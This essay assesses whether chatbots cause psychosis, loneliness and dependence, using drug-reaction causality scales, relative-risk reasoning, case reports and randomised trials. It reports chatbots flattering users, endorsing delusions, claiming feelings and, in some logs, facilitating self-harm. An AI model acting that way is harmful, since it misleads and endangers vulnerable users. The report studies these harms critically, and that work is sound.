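If the chatbot made a difference, it could have done so in several ways. It caused her illness in the fullest sense if she would otherwise have stayed well. It triggered the illness if she was prone to such episodes and the conversations brought on one that a bereavement or several bad nights would have brought on later. It worsened the illness if she was already unwell and the conversations turned two weeks of odd ideas into ten weeks and a hospital stay. It failed to interrupt the illness if she would have been just as ill with no chatbot, but a better one would have slowed her down by telling her that the equations were wrong.

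Höfler notes that almost all mental disorders have several causes. Triggering and worsening an illness both pass the but-for test, although the loss is smaller than in the first case, which is the only one some people would call causation. If the chatbot brought an episode forward by three years, she lost three healthy years, and if it turned two weeks of illness into ten, she lost eight healthy weeks. A chatbot that only failed to interrupt the illness did no harm compared with no chatbot, but may have done harm compared with a safer design.

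Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that chatbots are a permissive environment that amplifies and stabilises latent vulnerabilities, rather than a causal agent of psychosis. Such an environment can still be a but-for cause, meaning that the person would not have developed psychosis without it.

It is hard to tell whether an illness is new or an existing one has worsened. In the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, raters suspected a first mental illness in 45% and a worsening of an existing one in 11%. The raters often disagreed about first illnesses, with a kappa of only 0.35 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). More than half of the accounts people wrote about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those written by relatives and others. Relatives may not have known about earlier illnesses or thought to mention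 them, so some of the "first" illnesses were probably not the first.

### How doctors judge a suspected drug reaction

Doctors have the same problem with medicines. A patient who gets a rash after starting a new tablet may be reacting to it or may have caught a virus. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* examined ten methods for deciding such cases and found that they combined five main criteria: whether the timing is plausible, whether anyone has described the reaction before, whether something else could explain it, whether the patient improves after stopping the drug (withdrawal), and whether the reaction returns when the patient takes it again (re-exposure).

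One of the most widely used methods comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization, and is therefore known as the WHO-UMC system. It has six categories, which Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, summarises. The four that express a judgment about cause are:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, the response to withdrawal fits, and the event is objective and specific. Re-exposure confirms the link if necessary.
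- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, another explanation is unlikely, and the patient responded to withdrawal in a way that makes clinical sense. Re-exposure isn't required.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about withdrawal may be missing or unclear.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations.

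The remaining two categories are for reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess. The physics case is "possible" because the timing fits, but bipolar disorder could also explain the woman's illness.

Raters can disagree about which of these categories applies. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had each of 48 suspected drug reactions judged by two experienced raters using the WHO-UMC system. The two raters chose the same category in 34 cases. Agreement was complete for "certain" but only 55% for "probable" and 60% for "possible", the categories where most serious chatbot cases would probably fall.

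### Scoring the physics case

In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) proposed a more explicit method with ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more means that a drug reaction is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The table applies the scale to the woman's delusions, following the instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injuries from drugs.

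| Question | Points for yes / no | Her score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | 0 or +1 | Psychiatrists have published detailed cases, but a rater could call them inconclusive. |
| Did the illness appear after the exposure began? | +2 / −1 | +2 | This assumes that she had no delusions before the first conversation. |
| Did it improve after withdrawal? | +1 / 0 | 0 | She started medication on the same day. |
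| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 / −1 | 0 | She didn't go back to the chatbot. |
| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | −1 or 0 | Bipolar disorder could, if she has it. |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | Nobody tried one. |
| Were there toxic levels in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | The question doesn't apply. |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | Nobody has checked. |
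| Did she react similarly in the past? | +1 / 0 | 0 | There is no record of it. |
| Did objective evidence confirm the illness? | +1 / 0 | +1 | Hospital staff observed her delusions. |

She scores between 2 and 4, again "possible". The question about other causes matters most. She doesn't lose a point for her earlier depression, because the instructions distinguish risk factors from alternative causes. If a thorough assessment excluded bipolar disorder, sleep loss and every other explanation, she would get 2 points for that question, and her total would rise to 5 or 6, or "probable". She would reach that category without any evidence from withdrawal, even though the scale's description of "probable" requires it.

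A Naranjo score of 5 is meaningful for medicines. Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm*, studied 1,579 suspected reactions in Japanese hospital patients. Physicians concluded that 63% of all the suspected reactions were real, and 94% of those that scored at least 5. However, those physicians could consult the published literature on each drug. Far less has been published on chatbots, so nobody knows what a score of 5 would mean for them.

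Stopping the chatbot and starting medication on the same day lowers her score by only one point, but it removes what could have been the best evidence in the case. Her recovery is what we would expect if the chatbot had made her ill, but also if she had an unrelated illness that responds to medication. Hospital may also have given her regular sleep and a rest from family arguments, and some episodes end without treatment. Separating these explanations would have meant changing one thing at a time, for example by stopping the chatbot and waiting a week before starting medication, but few doctors would leave a delusional patient untreated for that purpose.

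In the variant where she never saw a doctor, she took no medication, and her conviction faded within two weeks of her last conversation. She gains the point for withdrawal but loses the one for objective evidence, so her total is the same. The evidence about cause is better, though she may have stopped using the chatbot because she was already recovering.

### Criteria that carry over badly

Timing carries over well to conversations, since every message has a date and time. Several other criteria don't.

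The dose of a tablet usually doesn't depend on how ill the patient is, but a person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot for longer. Her worst nights would then coincide with her longest conversations even if the conversations were harmless, so scoring a point for a link between dose and symptoms would be misleading. Hours are also a crude measure of dose, because an hour of recipes counts the same as an hour of praise for a mistaken theory.

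Re-exposure requires the patient to take the same thing twice. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, and developers replace the underlying models, so a user who returns after three months may be talking to a different system. For the placebo question, the equivalent could be a chatbot that talks just as warmly and for just as long but never endorses a doubtful belief. A researcher could build one, but no hospital has one available. Chatbot use also has no measurement equivalent to a drug's level in the blood.

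Checking whether a harm fades after someone stops using the chatbot works better for mood and sleep than for relationships. A drug leaves the body after a patient stops taking it, but the sisters' quarrel would continue after the woman closed her account. If they are still not speaking a year later, that is not evidence that the chatbot played no part in the quarrel.

Gaps of this kind are common with medicines too. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that the answer to four of the ten questions was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. A scale designed for the specific injury may work better. LiverTox describes a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers agreed in 45% of cases using the Naranjo scale and in 72% using one designed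 for the liver. A scale for chatbots could drop the blood test and add questions about who first raised the false belief, whether the person was already sleeping badly, and whether the chatbot ever disagreed.

### From a group's risk to one person's case

Another approach compares groups of people. Relative risk, or RR, is the risk of an illness among people with some exposure divided by the risk among similar people without that exposure. In a made-up example, 20 in every 100,000 people who don't use chatbots develop delusions in a year, and 30 in every 100,000 similar heavy users do. The relative risk is 30/20, or 1.5. If the heavy users would have had 20 cases without chatbots, then chatbots account for the other 10, which is a third of the 30.

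In general, if the risk is R₁ among users and R₀ among non-users, the share of users' cases that the chatbots caused is (R₁ − R₀)/R₁. Dividing the top and bottom by R₀ gives:

**Probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR**

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 heavy users | Cases the chatbots caused | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | one third |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | one half |
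| 3 | 60 | 40 | two thirds |

Without further information about the individuals, the probability that a chatbot caused the illness is the same for every user who falls ill. In court, this means that at a relative risk of 1.5, none of the 30 people can show that a chatbot more likely than not caused their illness, so the developers pay nothing, although their products made ten people ill. At a relative risk of 3, all 60 can win, and the developers pay for 20 illnesses their products did not cause.

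In a 1982 case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination, a federal court held that a relative risk above two meant a better than even chance that the vaccine was responsible (quoted on a lawyer's blog, Schachtman Law, 2011). *Methods to recognize work-related cancer* reports that some national insurance schemes accept a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubles the risk. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that South Korea has calculated the probability of causation in compensation cases over radiation and cancer since 2005.

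The formula assumes that the relative risk reflects the effect of chatbots, which it won't if people who are already becoming ill use them more. It also assumes that this risk applies to the person in question. The 1.5 in the example could be an average of two very different groups. Perhaps 90,000 of the heavy users are robust and have 15 cases with or without chatbots, while the other 10,000 are vulnerable and have 15 cases with chatbots but would have 5 without them. The relative risk would then be 3 for vulnerable users, so the probability that a chatbot caused a given case would be two thirds among them and zero among robust users.

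The formula is also correct only if chatbots prevent no cases. If they prevented 5 of the original 20 by keeping lonely people company, but caused 15 others, there would still be 30 cases and a relative risk of 1.5. The formula would give one third as the share of cases caused by chatbots, when the true share was one half.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection, that the formula can miss cases in which an exposure only makes the harm happen sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two exposed people, A and B, and an unexposed twin of each. A and A's twin both die during the study, but A dies first. B and B's twin survive. Half of the exposed people and half of the unexposed people die, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though A died early because of the exposure.

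The objection is especially relevant to chatbots, because triggering an illness often means making it start earlier. If chatbots made a thousand vulnerable people ill at 25 instead of 30, a study that followed them to 40 might find no extra cases, while a shorter study would find some. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, concludes that the formula gives only a lower bound, provided the evidence applies to the person concerned. On this view, a relative risk below 2 doesn't rule out a probability above one half.

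Schachtman Law replies that such objections may be true in principle, but that anyone who relies on them has to prove them. It adds that researchers can study a susceptible subgroup separately if there is serious evidence that one exists. This is a fair answer in a lawsuit, where somebody bears the burden of proof, but it is less persuasive as a rule for counting cases. A relative risk of 1.5 would be a poor reason to record every user's illness as unrelated to chatbots.

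### A published case of new psychosis

Case reports can add detail missing from group figures. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional they treated in San Francisco. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but had never had psychosis or mania.

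After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But during a second sleepless night it also listed traces of him online, wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and told her she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him. Her doctors started antipsychotic drugs, paused the stimulant and gradually reduced the antidepressant. She recovered and went home after seven days.

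As in the physics case, too many things changed at once to infer the cause of her psychosis from her recovery. Her relapse three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT, is hard to interpret as a re-exposure test for the same reason. Her psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she had slept little because of air travel. Pierre and colleagues add that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which was by then running GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate". This is some evidence that she could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot.

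Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's role in such cases may be more coincidental than causal, but they conclude from the transcripts that ChatGPT clearly helped her first delusions form. A psychiatrist not involved in the case told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Both could be right. The transcripts make it plausible that ChatGPT triggered or worsened her illness. They are weaker evidence that it caused the illness on its own, because she had been awake for 36 hours and brought the idea about her brother to the chatbot herself. On the WHO-UMC criteria, her case would probably rate no higher than "possible".

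Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that drug-safety monitors typically need several reports of the same event to identify a safety signal, and that the centre judges a series of cases by different criteria from a single case.

### Chat logs from 19 people

The largest close study of such transcripts is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, by a team led from Stanford University. The team collected logs from 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project. That project also supplied the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, so the same people may appear in both studies, and the two should not count as independent evidence. Journalists had corroborated the events in some cases.

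The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many for the researchers to read closely. After reading samples, they drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots might write, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A language model scored each message against the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand and agreed with the model on 78% of them. Some codes were much less reliable, and agreement on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance.

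Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, so the physics case has many real counterparts. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the participants died by suicide. Some of the replies to suicidal users apparently failed to interrupt a crisis, and others could have worsened it.

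The study also found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The researchers accept that affection may keep people talking, but also that people who were already going to talk for hours may be more likely to invite affection.

The study cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. Everyone in the sample had used a chatbot and reported harm, and the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Without a comparison group, the team could not calculate relative risk. It also had no official diagnoses and little information about participants' lives outside the conversations. The study is good evidence that chatbots repeatedly encouraged people who were delusional, but it cannot show whether those people would have recovered sooner, or never fallen ill, without the chatbots.

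### What a full log can and cannot prove

A complete log can show what the chatbot said, who first raised an idea, and whether the chatbot ever challenged it. Message times show when the user was awake, and the early messages may show whether she was already unwell.

A chat log can't show what happened outside the conversation. The user may have stopped taking a medicine, quarrelled with her sister about money, or used a second chatbot. It also isn't always clear whether a user means what she writes. One of the 19 participants began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. A reader of that log might struggle to find the message where the participant began to believe this.

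Researchers can learn part of what would have happened otherwise by giving the same conversation to a different model. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of such spirals. A replay of the woman's log could show that another chatbot would have questioned her equations on the second night, but not whether she would have listened. Simulated users don't solve this problem. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,160 scenarios based on reported cases, but the scenarios fixed the users' decline in advance, so better replies could not have prevented it.

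Some logs would be much stronger evidence than others. Suppose that on the first night the woman pastes in forty pages of notes, writes that she hasn't slept for three days, and accuses her family of hiding her work. The chatbot may have made her worse, but she was almost certainly unwell before the conversation began. Suppose instead that she begins with ordinary questions about a physics documentary and logs off by eleven each night for three weeks. The chatbot is the first to call her idea a discovery and the first to suggest that her family feels threatened by it, and her messages start to run past midnight only after that. This second log would be strong evidence against the idea that her illness caused the conversations, and "probable" would be a reasonable verdict if her doctors also found no sign of bipolar disorder. The verdict would not be "certain", because a first manic episode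 could have begun in the fourth week by coincidence.

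## What do trials and population studies show about cause?

With enough users, coincidences like that one are certain to happen. The American suicide rate was about 14 per 100,000 in 2023 and slightly lower in 2024. At the 2023 rate, about 14,000 of every 100 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 270 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anybody. ChatGPT alone has 900 million weekly users. At the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year.

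Some of these deaths would follow months of intimate conversation with a chatbot by coincidence. If one in fifty did, there would be 280 such cases a year among 100 million users. There are 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, and not all of them concern a death.

The calculation doesn't show that chatbots are safe. If they raised the suicide rate among these users by 1%, 140 more people would die each year. But a yearly total of about 14,000 typically varies by around 120 (the square root of 14,000) through chance, so the extra deaths would be almost impossible to detect. The users' normal suicide rate is also uncertain, because they may be younger, lonelier or healthier than the general population.

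A cluster of similar cases is strong evidence when the injury is otherwise very rare. Doctors connected thalidomide with severe limb defects around 1961 because those defects are normally so rare. Suicide and delusions are too common for a cluster alone to be strong evidence. Reporters who have covered one chatbot case also look for others, while nobody collects deaths that followed months of watching television. A cluster can still suggest what to study, and it would be much better evidence if it tracked a change in exposure, such as cases rising in the weeks after a company released a more flattering model and falling after the company withdrew it.

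### Trials of loneliness and attachment

Testing for general causation requires comparing people who differ in exposure but are otherwise alike. Randomised trials do this by assigning people to groups by chance.

In the best-known trial, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The effects were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used voice were about 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely at the end than people who typed, depending on the voice. Those who discussed personal topics were about 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose freely,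 but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

Even these figures need caution because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time people spent talking. The assigned mode affected that time, with the voice groups talking for longer, so holding it constant partly undoes the randomisation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain why participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month.

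In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warmer chatbot has different effects from a colder one. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

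The warmer versions made people more attached. Participants' sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions. But there was no detectable difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). Even a small average effect is therefore unlikely. Warmth also had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection.

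Kirk and colleagues also calculated a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one more showed a pattern of growing sadder at goodbyes while liking the chatbot less. The number was 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political conversations with a cold one. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it isn't an injury by any of the usual tests of severity, because someone could show it and still sleep, work and see friends normally.

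One of their results depends on the baseline. People they assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse and the politics group was better. This second comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the emotional group may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

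### Compared with no chatbot

Controlled trials of chatbots have produced mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. But with only about ninety people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

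Some trials have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which, on four of the seven days, people who had just talked to a companion chatbot were less lonely than the control group. The control group's loneliness also fell over the week, perhaps because participants found the daily check-ins caring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness app improved more than students without one. It also cites a study in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

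The most direct evidence of harm comes from a trial in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also reported seeing more people in person. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not detectably change.

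Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some of those who stopped using it said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. If that explains the result, a chatbot could make people lonelier because they ask others for help less often, even if every reply were accurate and nobody used it for company.

Participants in the trial knew which group they were in, which could have affected their behavior and their answers. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, although an analysis that accounted for this gave similar results. Two weeks after the trial, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, but among people who shared their ChatGPT data, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The two weeks may have restored old habits, or something other than AI use may explain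 part of the effect.

These findings are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening even if months of such evenings leave a person with fewer friends. The week-long experiment measured loneliness just after each chat, so it could detect short-term relief but not a gradual loss of friends. Averages also hide differences between people. An average shift of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed a little or that one person in ten changed a lot.

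### Heavy users

Much of the alarming evidence concerns heavy use. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Someone may have talked more because they were having a miserable month.

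A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found a similar association outside the trial. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, without anyone reading them, and 4,076 users answered a survey. The heaviest users of voice mode had more emotional conversations than randomly chosen voice users and were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. A small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content. The survey appeared as a pop-up, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

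The evidence about heavy use is correlational in both the platform data and the trial, which Phang and colleagues present as agreeing on this point. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, both sources would show the same association even if chatbots made no one lonelier.

Following people over time can help establish whether heavy use or low well-being came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end, but there was a small indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used the app heavily at the second survey spent less time with others and had lower well-being. However, the second survey measured all three at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others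 first and turned to the app afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample was also missing from the second survey.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. They surveyed participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when loneliness was measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The study is weak support for a causal claim because it was exploratory and its finding depends on which measure the researchers used.

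*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts instead of surveys. Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started using the app during a period of loneliness, after a bereavement or when a relationship ended. Those experiences could have caused both the app use and the distress in the posts, and comparison groups can't easily correct for them when they happen shortly before someone starts using the app.

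People with few friends may be particularly at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. This may mean that isolated people are more easily hurt, or that the unhappiest of them are the most likely to seek support.

### Experiments on flattering advice

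The evidence of cause is clearest for sycophancy's short-term effect on people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which most human judges had found the narrator at fault, then read a chatbot's reply that either supported the narrator or agreed with the judges. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not.

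After the live conversations, people who had used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the invented disputes, where nobody had a stake. In both experiments, people trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so their ratings did not show that its advice might be worse.

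A difference this large between randomised groups is good evidence that sycophantic replies caused it. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after a single exposure, and didn't check whether participants apologised a week later. They also chose mild conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, and feeling slightly more justified about a quarrel over the washing-up isn't an epistemic harm.

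In the first experiment, the comparison chatbot reply sided with the people who thought the narrator was wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people reconsider rather than flattery making them complacent. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, separated the two by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that some of the original effect depended on the comparison.

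Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in twelve sessions. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one became more inclined to take personal problems to it rather than to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. They spent no less time with other people. They were also no less willing to admit they might be wrong, which is evidence against a general loss of judgement, at least over three weeks.

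Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people can come to rely on chatbots for comfort without intending to. They suggest that emotional support often arises incidentally, as when someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague, and that a good experience makes that person more likely to turn to the chatbot next time. Their main evidence comes from the same 981-person trial that Fang and colleagues reported, so it isn't independent confirmation. Among participants who discussed personal topics every day, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

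The researchers assigned the topics randomly, so the differences between the groups are reasonable evidence of cause. They are weaker evidence that the shift happens incidentally, because it was largest among people told to discuss personal matters. The free-choice group is closer to ordinary use. A stated preference also doesn't show that a friendship has been damaged. Someone might prefer to tell a chatbot about a bad day at work and still have dinner with the same friends every Friday.

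### Danish psychiatric records

None of these studies concerns psychosis. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the largest source on serious mental illness, a Danish study by the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard's group. The group searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 patients in one region's psychiatric services from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Two assessors then read the 181 matching notes, which concerned 126 patients, and judged whether each note was compatible with a harmful effect.

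The assessors identified 38 such patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The assessors also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less alone.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give a rate of injury, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and the records probably missed many users, both harmed and unharmed. The assessors also required only that the chatbot had potentially contributed, so their count could include a patient whose delusion was about ChatGPT but who would have been equally ill without it. Mentions rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. The group states that the study does not demonstrate cause. It does show that psychiatrists encounter such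 cases in ordinary practice, as well as in newspapers and lawsuits.

### Why trials miss rare injuries

A trial in which nobody becomes psychotic may seem reassuring, but the "rule of three" shows how little it rules out. Suppose that each participant has a probability *p* of suffering the injury. The chance that none of *n* participants suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would be reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

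(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

If a trial of 1,000 people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 300,000 of 100 million similar users would be injured. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take a trial of 3 million people with no injuries.

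The limit also applies only to people like the participants, with similar exposure. Fang and colleagues' participants used the chatbot for an average of just over five minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in the whole trial, while the woman in the physics case talked to hers for 210 hours. Researchers can also count only the harms they look for, and the trial measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, but not delusions.

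A single case of psychosis in a trial wouldn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some people become psychotic anyway. If 20 in every 100,000 people develop delusions each year, the expected number of coincidental cases in a four-week trial of 1,000 people is 0.015. If chatbots doubled the risk, the expected number would be 0.03, and a trial that small couldn't detect the difference. Detecting a doubling reliably would take roughly 110,000 people in each group, followed for a year. No ethics committee would let researchers enrol people prone to psychosis and assign half of them to a flattering chatbot.

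Other designs are more practical. Researchers could ask people admitted with a first psychosis how they had used chatbots before they became ill, and ask the same of similar people who stayed well. This would take hundreds of patients rather than hundreds of thousands of volunteers, though some patients might misremember and others might already have been falling ill when they began long conversations. A company could also release a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users and, with their consent, compare hospital admissions between the two groups. This would require an enormous number of users, which OpenAI has.

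### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965, Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. He didn't intend them as a checklist or a scoring system. Only one of them, timing, is essential, because a cause must come before its effect. The table applies all nine to three claims about chatbots.

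| Consideration | Psychosis | Dependence or loneliness | Distorted judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength: how large is the effect? | Unknown | Small on average | About 1 point in 7 after one live conversation |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Many similar accounts, but no comparison groups | Trials agree on attachment to warmer chatbots less clearly than surveys do on heavy use, and disagree on loneliness | Both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments agree, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on related outcomes |
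| Specificity: is the effect tied to this cause? | No, psychosis has many causes | No, loneliness has many causes | Partly, since the experiments varied the chatbot's agreement |
| Timing: does exposure come first? | Often unclear | Clear in trials, unclear in most surveys | Clear |
| Gradient: does more exposure have more effect? | Unknown, since heavy use may be a symptom | Attachment peaks with moderately warm chatbots | Largely untested |
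| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, repeated endorsement of false beliefs | Yes, less contact with people | Yes, one-sided advice |
| Coherence: does it fit what else is known? | Partly, but no clear surge in clinical cases has appeared | Yes, lonely people also seek out chatbots | Yes, people like being told they are right |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the outcome? | No trials | Yes, but the effects are small or mixed | Yes, in the short term |
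| Analogy: do similar causes have similar effects? | People sometimes adopt a close companion's delusion | Giving up social media can increase time spent with others | Flattering friends can also give bad advice |

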